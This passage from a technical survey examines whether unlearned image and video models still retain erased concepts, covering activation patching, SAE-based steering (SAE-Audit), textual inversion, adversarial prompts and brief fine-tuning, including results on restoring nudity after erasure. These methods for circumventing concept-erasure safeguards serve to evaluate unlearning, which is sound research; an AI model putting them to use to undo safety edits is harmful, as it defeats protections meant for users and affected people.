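$$D_c=\frac{1}{16}\exp\Bigl(-\sum_u p_c(u)\log p_c(u)\Bigr).$$

If all layers contribute equally, $D_c$ is 1, and if one layer does everything, it is 1/16. Multiplying by 16 gives an effective number of layers. To measure how hard each concept was to unlearn, Zhang and colleagues repeated the unlearning with seven kinds of anchor, the substitute concept that the edit points the name towards. The target residual is the average response that remained, as a fraction of the original:

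| Category | Dispersion | Effective layers | Share of the strongest layer (%) | Target residual | Correlation of dispersion with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic styles | 0.658 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 0.857 | 0.41 |
| Objects | 0.633 | 10.1 | 26.3 | 0.811 | 0.40 |
| Celebrities | 0.229 | 3.7 | 72.4 | 0.072 | 0.37 |

Differences in measurement probably explain most of why objects and styles appear far harder to unlearn than celebrities. Combined with the paper's figures for the average drop in response, these residuals imply an original response of about 0.3 for objects and styles, which is typical of a CLIP similarity, and 0.95 for celebrities, which is typical of a recognition rate. CLIP similarity never falls far, even when unlearning succeeds. When SPEED unlearned dogs with the best anchor, the CLIP score kept 84% of its original value, although a classifier found dogs in only 3%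 of the images. The choice of measure may also explain some of the difference in dispersion.

The correlations compare concepts within a category, so they avoid this problem. More dispersed concepts tended to leave a larger residual, but a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the relationship with dogs and corgis. The effect of unlearning "dog" was spread over more layers than the effect of unlearning "corgi", and the result depended much more on the anchor:

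| Anchor | Dogs still recognised (%) | Corgis still recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty text | 97.5 | 17.5 |
| "Ground" | 74.5 | 8.0 |
| A similar but distinct animal | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The similar animal was a cat for dogs and a dachshund for corgis. The paper's explanation is that "dog" covers many visual forms, while a corgi has a fairly fixed look. The scoring could also contribute, since a picture of another breed counts as a success for corgis but a failure for dogs.

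SELECT's tracing shows where SPEED's edit acts when the prompt contains the concept's name. SPEED changes only the matrices that process text, so the experiment maps the concept's link to its name. A widely spread effect doesn't mean the concept's visual features are strongly connected. SELECT also didn't test whether concepts with widely spread effects are easier to recover after the edit.

### Patching an unlearned model

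To test the feature link, the run that receives the activations should have an empty or neutral prompt. In one version of the experiment, researchers would give the unlearned model a feature prompt for an animal with a long mane and save its activations around the neck. They would copy these into a second run of the same model, with the same starting noise and a neutral prompt, and count how often hooves and a long muzzle appeared elsewhere in the image. They must copy only the neck activations, because copying the whole layer could copy the hooves too. If hooves appeared more often than they did after the same swap in a reference model, the mane would still be affecting them through something learned from horses.

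In another version, researchers would save a layer's activations while the original model draws a horse, then insert them into the unlearned model. If a horse appeared, the unlearned model's later layers could still turn those activations into a picture. The choice of layer and the number of steps matter, since a swap near the output at every step would just reproduce the original model's picture. Suppose an early swap raised the detector rate from 1% to 25% in the unlearned model and from 0% to 8% in a reference model. The inserted activations and general drawing ability would account for 8 points of the unlearned model's 24-point rise, and the other 16 would suggest that it retained knowledge of horses.

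UCE and ESD-x change only cross-attention layers, so replacing the outputs of all those layers with the original model's, at every step and for both predictions used in guidance, would make the unlearned model produce exactly the original picture. Because this result is known in advance, patching can reveal more about methods that change the rest of the network, such as ESD-u and gradient ascent.

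No published study appears to have done either version on an unlearned image model, leaving aside work that injects single SAE directions. The nearest experiments are these:

| Experiment | Who has done it |
|---|---|
| Restoring activations in an original image model after corrupting the prompt | Basu and colleagues in 2023, and again in 2024 |
| Withholding the concept's name from chosen layers of an original image model | Basu and colleagues in 2024; Zarei and colleagues |
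| Moving an unlearned image model's weights into the original, layer by layer | Zhang and colleagues |
| Copying the original's activations into an unlearned image model | no known study |
| Copying one feature's activations into an unlearned image model and counting other features | no known study |

Research on language models is further along. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) patched activations and restored parameters in two unlearned 7-billion-parameter models, then measured how much of the target knowledge returned. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) also uses patching to evaluate unlearning.

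Techniques for swapping activations locally in an image model already exist, but researchers have so far used them to erase concepts. *ActErase* (2026) replaces a concept's activations with harmless ones and uses a mask, because swapping whole layers often spoils unrelated parts of the picture. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* replaces the activations where it detects the concept with activations from elsewhere in the same picture. To test the feature link in the reverse direction, researchers could apply the same replacement to a horse's mane alone and see whether the hooves deteriorate.

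### Why a swap can mislead

Patching one layer at a time can miss a concept that depends on several. If two layers can each supply the outline of a horse, corrupting only one changes little, so both look unimportant. If the horse needs both layers at once, restoring only one does nothing, so the concept looks erased even though the model retains it.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found effects of this kind in GPT-2, a small language model, on a task of picking the right name to end a sentence. They scored the model by how much it preferred the right name over the wrong one. Restoring one attention head had an effect of 2.58, the largest of any head, but corrupting it had an effect of only 0.29, the twelfth largest. Corrupting the 26 heads in the known mechanism lowered the score by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Once the 26 heads were corrupted, the other heads,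 which had helped before, pushed the model towards the wrong name.

Testing every combination of layers is impractical, but interactions between layers tend to shrink as the clean and corrupted activations become more alike. "Horse" and "donkey" therefore make a better pair than "horse" and an empty prompt, although the swap then tests only what distinguishes the two animals. Swapping in both directions also helps, since the difference between the two effects measures the interaction.

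The method of corruption can also change the result. In tests of factual recall in a larger version of GPT-2, Zhang and Nanda found that Gaussian noise produced peaks two to five times as high as replacing the word with a similar one. They recommend replacement, because noise may put the network into states it doesn't normally enter. The 2023 map of Stable Diffusion relied on Gaussian noise, so some of the layers it identified as causal might differ if "Van Gogh" were replaced with another painter's name instead. LocoGen and the study of diffusion transformers used replacement prompts.

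Zhang and Nanda also found that the choice of metric changed which components appeared important, and that probabilities can hide components that work against the right answer. SELECT's formula has a similar problem. It sets every negative effect to zero, so a layer whose unlearned version made dogs more recognisable would appear to have no effect.

The inserted activation may also be one that the receiving model never produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention moved activations outside their natural range, even when the model's behaviour looked right. Moving activations between two models adds to this risk. If the original model's horse activation makes the unlearned model draw a horse, the unlearned model's later layers can still turn that activation into a horse, but perhaps no mane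 or prompt would ever lead the unlearned model to produce it.

A failed transfer is just as ambiguous. Unlearning may have changed how the network encodes everything, so that the later layers can't use the original model's activations even though the unlearned model still has its own state for a horse. Researchers could check for this by transferring the original's state for a cow, which the unlearned model should still be able to draw. If the cow doesn't appear either, the failed horse transfer can't show whether the unlearned model still represents horses.

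## Restoring a concept through sparse directions in the activations

Activation patching copies a layer's state from one run, and that state can include most of a picture, while a fixed direction carries much less information. If adding the same small vector at every position and step makes an unlearned model generate cats in many different scenes, the vector can't have supplied the layout of any of them.

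Shi and colleagues' SAE-Audit (November 2026) uses this idea. It compares the activations of the original and unlearned models to find directions that unlearning has weakened, then adds them back while the unlearned model generates an image. It doesn't change the weights or prompts.

### Splitting activations into units

At each position in the picture, a layer of Stable Diffusion computes one number per channel, and the deeper layers have 1,280 channels. Single channels are hard to interpret because each can respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates the whole list of numbers, $h$, as a sum of a few directions from a much larger stock:

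$$h\;\approx\;b+\sum_i z_i\,d_i ,\qquad z=\operatorname{TopK}\bigl(\operatorname{ReLU}(W_e(h-b)+b_e)\bigr).$$

Each direction $d_i$ belongs to one unit, and $z_i$ is the strength of that unit's response. ReLU sets negative responses to zero, and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest. Training adjusts the matrix $W_e$, the offsets $b$ and $b_e$, and the directions to bring the sum as close as possible to the true activation. SAE-Audit uses four times as many units as channels, so a layer with 1,280 channels gets 5,120 units, of which at most 32 are active at any position.

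A concept usually activates several units, and other concepts may activate some of the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) therefore switch off a unit only if the target concept activates it and no concept on a list of ordinary concepts does.

The evidence that the units are the network's own building blocks is weak. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known components. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the components, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. On real activations, SAEs with partly random directions or responses did about as well as fully trained ones at causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*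 (2025) reports that even SAEs trained on networks with random weights can get similar interpretability scores. A direction that restores cats is therefore informative only when compared with other directions.

### From matched prompts to a direction

SAE-Audit has five stages and begins with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same prompt with a dog. For an artist's style, the second prompt describes a realist painting of the same scene, and for Pikachu, it describes a yellow cartoon bear. Each concept has five kinds of scene, with four pairs of prompts per kind and ten starting noises per pair, which makes 200 trials. SAE-Audit builds the direction from three kinds of scene, sets its strength on the fourth and tests it on the fifth. A trial counts only if the original model generates a cat for the cat prompt but not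 for the dog prompt, and the unlearned model generates no cat for the cat prompt.

The next stage chooses layers. For each trial and each of 38 candidate layers, let $\delta$ be the original model's average activation for the cat prompt minus its average activation for the dog prompt. The audit ranks the layers in two ways:

$$\text{contrast}=\frac{\|\operatorname{mean}(\delta)\|}{\|\operatorname{sd}(\delta)\|},\qquad \text{relative effect}=\frac{\|\operatorname{mean}(\delta)\|}{\operatorname{mean}\|h_{\text{dog}}\|} .$$

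Layers rank high on contrast when the difference is consistent across trials, and high on relative effect when the difference is large compared with the layer's usual activity. The audit runs once with the top three layers from each ranking.

The third stage trains an SAE for each chosen layer, using only the original model's activations. Unlearning therefore has no influence on the SAE's units, and the same SAE can encode activations from both the original and unlearned models.

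The fourth stage scores the units. Let $\mu_i$ be the average difference in unit $i$'s response between the cat and dog prompts in the original model, $s_i$ the standard deviation of that difference, and $\mu'_i$ the average difference in the unlearned model. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, specificity $A$, persistence $R$ and the final score $V$ are

$$A_i=\frac{|\mu_i|}{s_i},\qquad R_i=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\mu_i)\,\mu'_i}{|\mu_i|},\,0,\,1\right),\qquad V_i=A_i\,(1-R_i).$$

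A unit scores highly if its activation reliably differed between cats and dogs in the original model but no longer does after unlearning. The audit keeps the ten best units per layer and records their original differences in a list $\pi$, with zeros for all other units.

The last stage adds this list to the unlearned model's activations. The audit encodes an activation, adds $\alpha\pi$ to the units' responses, decodes the result and puts back whatever the SAE had failed to reproduce. Decoding is linear, so everything else cancels and the whole procedure reduces to

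$$h'=h+\alpha\,\sigma\odot(W_d\,\pi),$$

where the columns of $W_d$ are the directions $d_i$, and $\sigma$ converts them back to each channel's normal scale. The added vector never depends on the prompt or the picture. The audit adds it only to the prediction that uses the prompt, so classifier-free guidance multiplies the resulting change in that prediction by 7.5.

An invented example with three units and two channels shows the arithmetic:

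| Unit | $\mu$ (original) | $s$ | $\mu'$ (unlearned) | $A$ | $R$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Unit 2 is the most specific to cats, but unlearning barely changed it, so it gets the lowest score. If the audit keeps two units, $\pi=(0.8,\,0,\,-0.5)$. Unit 3 responded more to dogs than to cats, so the direction reduces it. With $d_1=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $d_3=(0,\,1)$, the sum is

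$$0.8\,(0.6,\,0.8)-0.5\,(0,\,1)=(0.48,\,0.14).$$

For $\sigma=(2,\,1)$ and $\alpha=4$, the audit adds $(3.84,\,0.56)$ to the activation at every position.

Shi and colleagues tried seven strengths from 0.5 to 32 and kept the one with the highest average detector score on the validation scenes. As a control, they assigned the same values of $\pi$, in shuffled order, to an equal number of other units.

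### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The main experiment paired the six methods with 13 concepts, and 67 of the 78 pairs had enough valid trials to test. A pair counted as recovered if the direction scored significantly higher than the random control and raised the detector rate by at least 20 percentage points more than the control did.

This happened in 22 pairs with the contrast ranking, 37 with the relative ranking and 40 with at least one of them. The 40 include 26 of the 28 pairs for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles, characters and logos. The average detector rates with the relative ranking were:

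| What the audit adds to the unlearned model | All pairs (%) | Objects (%) | Styles (%) | Characters and logos (%) | Nudity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAE-Audit's direction | 40 | 68 | 24 | 17 | 66 |
| Direction from units chosen by SAeUron's rule | 35 | 62 | 22 | 20 | 21 |
| Full average difference, without an SAE | 20 | 20 | 37 | 4 | 18 |
| Another concept's direction | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
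| Random units | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

With the contrast ranking, SAE-Audit's average was 21%, again compared with 2% for random units. In the count of 40, each pair had two chances on the same test scenes. Shi and colleagues also describe the whole experiment as exploratory, because feedback from test images influenced how they built the direction and they had inspected the test scenes before the runs with the relative ranking.

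In the versions tested, five of the six methods change only cross-attention. The layers through which parts of the picture affect one another are therefore unchanged, so it is not surprising that they still respond to the original model's directions. The sixth method, ESD-u, changes only the other layers. Recovery succeeded in 5 of its 13 pairs, compared with 35 of 54 for the other methods. This is consistent with the completion test, in which ESD-u models finished fewer half-made pictures than ESD-x models. But ESD-u may instead have changed how those layers encode things in general, so that the old directions no longer work.

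It is less clear whether the audit finds what unlearning changed. With the contrast ranking, units that unlearning had weakened gave an average rate of 22%, compared with 4% for units it had left intact. But cats erased with UCE could evidently be brought back without knowing which units unlearning had weakened. In a follow-up that held the size of the added vector equal, SAE-Audit's rule for choosing units produced 8 detections in 48 images, while the rule from *SAeUron*, which selects units specific to the concept regardless of what unlearning did to them, produced 21.

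The choice of units also depends on how researchers measure the weakening. In the audit, each model normally generates its own picture from noise. When Shi and colleagues gave both models the same partly generated pictures, only two of the ten selected units stayed the same in two of the three layers, and four in the other.

### New scenes and a newer model

Two later tests used new scenes or images, and their results were much weaker. For cats unlearned with UCE, Shi and colleagues rebuilt the audit from public weights and fixed every setting before generating images for six new kinds of scene. They kept all 48 images, including those where the original model failed. Three people also rated a separate set of 80 images, 20 per condition.

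The other test used FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of Flux. A formula-based method called Double Projections had made the model unlearn English springer spaniels. The audit used new prompts and starting noises within the same kinds of scene.

| Condition | Cats: detector | Cats: people recognise a cat | Cats: people accept both cat and scene | Springers on FLUX: detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21/48 | 18/20 | 16/20 | 26/48 |
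| Unlearned model | 0/48 | 1/20 | 1/20 | 6/48 |
| With random direction | 0/48 | 2/20 | 1/20 | 8/48 |
| With SAE-Audit's direction | 7/48 | 12/20 | 10/20 | 11/48 |

The 7 detections in 48 images amount to 15%, too few to count as recovery under the 20-point rule. In the main experiment, the rate for the same concept and method was 68% or 76%, depending on the layer ranking. Part of the drop comes from the missing filter, since even the original model had detections in only 21 of 48 images. Still, the direction produced detections at only a third of the original model's rate.

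The human ratings are more favourable. People recognised a cat in 12 of 20 images, two-thirds as many as for the original model, and the scenes matched the prompts as often as with the random direction. The detector may be too strict, since people also recognised far more of the original model's cats than the detector did. But the two sets of images differ, so this comparison is rough.

On FLUX, SAE-Audit's direction produced just three more detections than the random direction, which produced two more than no intervention. The average score for springers was 0.142 with SAE-Audit's direction and 0.107 with the random one. Resampling the six kinds of scene put the difference between 0.013 and 0.066, so the effect may be real but is small.

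### What the direction brings with it

The direction comes from the original model, so it could supply the information that unlearning removed. To test its effect when the prompt doesn't name the concept, Shi and colleagues added an early version of the cat direction to an ESD-x model that had unlearned cats, and prompted the model for dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with 2 without the direction and 3 with a random one. Dogs appeared in 20 images, down from 32.

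The direction is a difference between cats and dogs, so it partly turns one into the other. Truck prompts are a cleaner test, and with them the cat direction produced cats in 5 of 40 images. The unlearned model produced no cats on its own or with a random direction. The direction can therefore evoke a cat even when the prompt is unrelated to cats.

Recovery shows that the unlearned model responds to the direction, but not how much knowledge of cats it retained. Unlearning may have only weakened the activations for cats, the direction may bypass a blocked route, or the model may construct a cat from the information in the direction. Shi and colleagues don't rule out any of these explanations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates a related problem in a language model, where patching along a direction activated a dormant pathway. Such an effect doesn't show which pathway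 the network normally uses.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes that evaluations should add as little new information as possible to the unlearned model. SAE-Audit does quite well by this standard because its direction consists of at most $3\times1{,}280=3{,}840$ numbers, which are the same for every scene. These numbers can make fur or pointed ears more likely, but they can't specify where a particular cat's ears belong. In the ten images where people accepted both the cat and the scene, the arrangement must have come from the network and the prompt.

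However, a network that can draw dogs already has most of that arrangement. Adding a cat's ears and eyes to an animal with a dog's general build might be enough, just as a model that never saw a zebra might draw a striped horse. Only a reference model could show how often this happens, but an ordinary, separately trained one would not work here. It would encode things along different directions, so the original model's cat direction would not represent cats in it.

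Using an invented creature would avoid this problem, as it would for feature prompts. Researchers would take the direction from the model that had learned the creature and add it to both the unlearned model and the original model, which had never learned the creature. These models share nearly all their weights, so the direction should work in both. If the creature appeared equally often in both models' images, the direction and general drawing ability would be enough to explain the result.

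A failure to recover the concept is also inconclusive. In a rare patching study of unlearned image models, Shi and colleagues copied the original model's complete activations at three layers into the unlearned model at every step for five pairs. Cats returned in 89% of images after ESD-x and 92% after UCE, but Van Gogh's style never returned after ESD-x. However, a text embedding trained on example pictures restored his style in every test image from the same model, so the patching evidently targeted the wrong layers.

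### A similar test on image classifiers

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied a similar test to classifiers, which label pictures instead of generating them. They took a vision transformer pretrained on the large ImageNet-21K collection, fine-tuned it on two sets of ten classes, and removed one class from each (birds and gas pumps) with twelve unlearning methods. For a picture of a bird, they then changed the response of each bird-specific SAE unit from its value in the unlearned model, $z'$, to

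$$\hat z=z'+\alpha\,(z-z'),$$

where $z$ is the original model's response to the same picture. With $\alpha=1$ this would restore the original value. They used $\alpha=10$, which overshoots it by nine times the difference.

For eight of the twelve methods, accuracy on the removed class exceeded 80% in at least one of the three layers tested, in both sets. For example, accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 100% for a method that trains on random labels. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress a class without deleting its representation.

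The result for one of the twelve methods casts doubt on this conclusion. This method fine-tunes the pretrained network again without any birds, which makes it close to a reference model, yet the test still raised its accuracy on birds from 0% to as much as 99.6%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to knowledge from pretraining, which is plausible. But the test supplies values from the original model's processing of the same bird image, multiplied by ten. That could be enough to make the network classify the image as a bird even if it had never learned what birds look like. Testing a network trained from scratch without birds would help separate the two explanations, as would a control with random units, which the study lacks.

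At the other extreme, EU-K, which resets layers of the network, stayed at 0% in every layer. Jang and colleagues interpret this as deletion, but the reset layers may instead have learned a new encoding in which the original model's values no longer mean anything.

The results for classifiers don't apply directly to generators. A few strong cues may be enough for a classifier to choose one of ten labels, but a generator has to produce a whole bird.

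### Fur without a cat

In many of SAE-Audit's unsuccessful images, only parts of the concept appear. For example, cat fur fills the frame, or a single eye and a nose appear at the edge. The model unlearned with MACE draws a white animal instead of Pikachu, and the direction gives it pointed ears, black eyes and cheek marks but no yellow coat. The direction for trucks sometimes produces box-shaped buildings or piles of wheels.

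Fragments also inflate the success rates. With the relative ranking, a detector found bicycles in 100% of the images for all five methods tested, but repeated bicycle frames covered the pictures. The prompts asked for a person with a bicycle, yet a detector found the person in only 1% of these images, compared with at least 99% for both the original and unlearned models.

Styles have the same problem. All five recovered style pairs concern Georges Seurat, who painted in small dots of colour. Shi and colleagues rescored two of them after adding the label "a pointillist painting" to the classifier's options. The rate at which it chose Seurat fell from 94% to 19% after ESD-x and from 78% to 22% after UCE. On the original model's pictures, the rate fell only from 88% to 75% in one case and stayed at 89% in the other, so the direction had mostly restored the dots.

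The timing of the intervention supports this reading. For most concepts, adding the direction only during the first half of the denoising steps kept most of the effect. For Seurat after ESD-x, however, adding it only during the first half gave a rate of 6%, compared with 88% for the second half. Late steps mainly add detail, so the model seems to have added dots to a nearly finished picture.

If the unlearned model draws fur without a cat, it may have lost the link between fur and the rest of the animal. But the fur could also come from the method, because SAE-Audit pushes every position towards the same features, including positions where the background or the eyes should be. A strong enough push might produce sheets of fur in the original model too. Researchers could check this by adding the same direction to both models under an empty prompt. If the original drew whole cats and the unlearned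 model drew only fur, unlearning would probably have weakened the link between the parts.

### Detecting a concept and steering it

Steering with SAE units can also spoil images for reasons unrelated to what a model has unlearned. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, by Cassano and colleagues, examined four SAE-based pipelines that suppress a concept by pushing its units strongly in the negative direction. At typical strengths, 19% to 84% of activation values fell outside the model's normal range. An automatic judge found artifacts such as grey patches in 43% to 61% of the images, compared with 1% to 2% without unlearning. The paper's alternative, which replaces activations only where the units detect the object, lowered the rate to between 8% and 22.5%.

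SAE-Audit adds activity instead of suppressing it, and doesn't change the part of the activations that the SAE can't reproduce. Its changes also seem gentler. In the runs that Shi and colleagues checked, an average of 0.42% of values fell outside the unlearned model's usual range, compared with 0.22% without the intervention. But this check covers one channel at a time, so it can't rule out unnatural combinations of normal values.

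In the replacement experiment, replacing only the patches where SAeUron's units detected the object removed it from 49% of images. Extending the replaced area by one patch on each side raised this to 85%. The units may have missed some of the object's edges, or the surrounding activations may have led later layers to draw the object again.

Units that locate features could help test the second explanation without steering. Researchers could place a horse's mane in a partly generated image, give the unlearned model an empty prompt, and record whether units for hooves activate elsewhere in the image before hooves are visible.

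## Teaching the concept back, and telling recovery from new learning

Some tests use example pictures to teach the concept back to the unlearned model, either by fitting a new word to the pictures or by briefly training the weights. Researchers invented both techniques to teach models new things, such as what one particular dog looks like. So if a model that unlearned horses generates them again after this training, it may have recovered what it knew, or it may have just learned from the examples what a horse looks like.

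### A new word, with the weights frozen

Textual inversion searches for a word that makes a model draw what the example pictures show. The weights stay fixed, and the search adjusts only the word's embedding $v$, the list of numbers that represents it at the input of the text encoder. The best embedding is the one with which the network predicts the noise in the spoiled example pictures most accurately:

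$$v^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,v,t)\bigr\|_2^2 .$$

This method uses the ordinary training loss but adjusts an embedding in the caption instead of the network's weights. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embedding has 768 numbers, which is too few to store a picture, so the visual detail has to come from the network.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues applied the technique to seven unlearning methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). On average across the methods, a classifier recognised the unlearned objects in 9.9% of images when the prompt named them and 57.9% when it used the fitted word. For artistic styles, people's ratings of likeness rose from 1.3 to 3.7 on a five-point scale.

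Lu and colleagues ran textual inversion on their seven unlearning methods with 100 pictures per concept. A detector then found the concept in 71.2% of images for UCE, 65.9% for ESD-x, 58.2% for RECE and 31.8% for ESD-u, but only 6.3% for STEREO, 6.2% for task vectors and 0.6% for gradient ascent. Searching for adversarial prompts, which are wordings that get past the unlearning, brought concepts back less often than textual inversion for five of the seven methods, and in at most 26.8% of images for any method.

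UCE, ESD-x and RECE edit only the layers where text enters the network, so it makes sense that a newly learned word embedding can bypass their edits. STEREO's low rate shows that its training against such embeddings works.

The result for gradient ascent is harder to interpret. The model may have lost the concept, or it may no longer respond properly to any new word. Fitting a word to something the model can still draw would help distinguish these explanations. A rate for the original model would also help, since even 71.2% might be close to the most that textual inversion can achieve.

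Frozen weights rule out some kinds of new learning, but not all. A fitted word works like an unusually precise description, so the network could still assemble a horse from parts it learned from other animals. Pham and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing concepts that are common in Stable Diffusion's training data with concepts that are probably absent. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the training data for one model. In both experiments, textual inversion worked significantly worse for what the model had not learned.

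This is good evidence that textual inversion depends on earlier training. But a digit model has far fewer parts to combine than Stable Diffusion, so the result doesn't show how much of the 57.9% could come from composition.

Pham and colleagues also found that words fitted to unlearned models work in the original model. They take this as a sign that unlearning only moved the concept to a different embedding. But a word that builds the concept from surviving features would also work in the original model, which has the same features.

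### Brief fine-tuning

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, let the weights change. They tried two kinds of light fine-tuning on models that had unlearned one of ten objects. DreamBooth ties a rare word to a few example pictures, while further training on the broader category limits side effects. The other method reverses ESD's objective, so that training pushes the model towards the concept instead of away from it. The average recognition rates were:

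| Unlearning method | Original (%) | Unlearned (%) | After reversed ESD (%) | After DreamBooth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88 | 0.48 | 76.68 | 46.98 |
| UCE | 74.88 | 11.24 | 48.80 | 58.25 |

In a timed test on cassette players, each reversal took less than seven minutes on one graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that the two unlearning methods suppress concepts without eliminating them.

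The reversed ESD result depends on which model supplies the training target. The paper's formula uses the weights $\theta$, while the unlearned model has the weights $\theta'$, which suggests the target comes from the original model. If so, the unlearned model is learning to copy a model that can draw churches, and a model that had never seen a church could probably do the same. But the paper also describes the method as using signals inside the unlearned model, so the source of the target is unclear.

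Some of the DreamBooth results look more like new learning than recovery. In the model unlearned with UCE, DreamBooth raised the rate for chain saws from 0% to 98.5%, well above the original model's 77.25%. It lowered the rate for golf balls, which UCE had barely suppressed, from 68.5% to 15%.

The style scores are harder to trust. For Caravaggio, the similarity between pictures and a description of the style was 0.226 in the original model, 0.099 after ESD and 0.971 after DreamBooth. CLIP usually gives well-matched pictures and phrases a score of about 0.3, so the last figure probably reflects an error or a different measure.

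### Concepts that return in video

In *PROBE*, Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) extend textual inversion to text-to-video models. They fit a few new words to reference videos from the original model while keeping the unlearned model's weights frozen. They then compare the original model, the unlearned model, and the unlearned model with the new words, using detectors, CLIP scores, human ratings and a detection score for each frame.

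PROBE adds a second term to the loss, which compares the model's guess at the finished video with the reference. Xie and colleagues argue that without it, a word fitted to dogs might settle for grass and leashes. But in a model that predicts noise, the two errors are proportional:

$$\|\hat z_0-z_0\|_2^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\|\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\|_2^2 .$$

The new term therefore gives more weight to the noisiest steps, where the overall content takes shape, but it is no better than the old one at separating a dog from a leash. It raised the object detection rate by 1.76 percentage points.

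The study covers two sizes of CogVideoX and one of Wan2.2, and three unlearning strategies. NegPrompt adds negative words during generation, SAFREE steers the model's response to the prompt, and T2VUnlearning changes the weights. Each cell shows the detector rate before and after probing:

| Strategy | Objects, CogVideoX-2B (%) | Nudity, CogVideoX-2B (%) | Nudity, CogVideoX-5B (%) | Nudity, Wan2.2-5B (%) |
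|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 56.23 | 56.14 | 56.08 | 67.28 |
| NegPrompt | 25.03 → 35.00 | 42.82 → 56.16 | 47.08 → 61.76 | 56.12 → 65.28 |
| SAFREE | 14.51 → 19.50 | 35.16 → 56.16 | 38.48 → 58.32 | 45.76 → 51.68 |
| T2VUnlearning | 7.44 → 10.32 | 19.63 → 28.90 | 11.12 → 12.40 | 18.64 → 31.28 |

NegPrompt and SAFREE do not change the model's weights, so the model still contains everything it learned. T2VUnlearning is more informative, and its object rate rose by less than three points. After probing, human ratings of how recognisable the objects were fell from 0.695 to 0.515 for T2VUnlearning and from 1.215 to 0.835 for NegPrompt, and rose only for SAFREE, from 0.660 to 0.790. The evidence that objects return in these videos is therefore weak.

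The search's starting point also mattered. For nudity after T2VUnlearning on the smaller CogVideoX, starting from the concept's own name gave 28.90%, while a random start gave 19.43%, no better than before probing. If the reference videos alone could teach the concept through a new word, a random start should have helped at least a little, so PROBE may mostly be restoring the old name's link to the concept. Another possibility is that the search from the random start got stuck.

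Xie and colleagues also report that suppressed concepts can return over successive frames. They average the detection score at each frame $j$ over $K$ videos,

$$R(j)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}d\bigl(I_j^{(k)}\bigr),$$

and look for a late start, a peak in the middle or a steady rise. With NegPrompt and SAFREE, parachutes flickered in and out even before probing, and probing added peaks at frames such as 3, 9 and 11. With T2VUnlearning, the curve stayed flat and close to zero.

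The paper describes a gradual rise in nudity even without probing. The rise must be small, because for NegPrompt on the smaller CogVideoX the score averaged 0.257 with a variance of only 0.0001, or a standard deviation of 0.01. If a concept returns late in a video, that does not show that earlier frames caused it, because these models denoise all the frames together and information can pass between frames in both directions. To test the feature link, researchers could insert a horse's mane into one frame and count hooves in the others.

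### Learning a style from nothing

A model trained without a concept can show how easily that concept is learned for the first time. For *Opt-In Art* (first titled *Art-Free Generative Models*), Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a text-to-image model on about nine million photographs after filtering out artworks. A check of 10,000 of the remaining pictures found no paintings. They also replaced CLIP's text encoder with one trained only on text, because CLIP was trained on images that include art.

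They then taught the model the styles of 17 artists by training a small set of added weights on 9 to 50 paintings per artist. The model's imitations scored 0.34 on an automatic measure of style similarity, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. When they added the same kind of weights to Stable Diffusion, which had trained on millions of artworks, people found the two models' imitations about equally good.

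After about twenty examples, earlier training on art made little visible difference. So if a model that has unlearned Van Gogh imitates him after brief fine-tuning, we learn almost nothing about what it had kept. This may not hold for objects, because a model can turn the colours, textures and outlines in photographs into a style, whereas a French horn has a particular structure.

StyleAligned, which trains no weights, did show a difference between the two models. It generates a new picture using attention features from a reference picture, and it scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 on the model trained on photographs. Further training had hidden this difference.

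### Comparing learning curves

The final detector rate is therefore less informative than how quickly the model gets there. Suppose researchers unlearn horses from one model and train a reference model on the same pictures minus every horse. They give both models the same few horse pictures with the same meaningless new word, so that any steering away from "horse" doesn't slow the unlearned model down. In this invented example, the detector rates are:

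| Training updates | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model (%) | 0 | 22 | 48 | 70 | 80 | 82 |
| Reference model (%) | 0 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 62 | 80 |

After 400 updates the models look the same. But the unlearned model reaches 50% after about 55 updates and the reference model after about 163. If $n$ is the number of updates needed, the saving is

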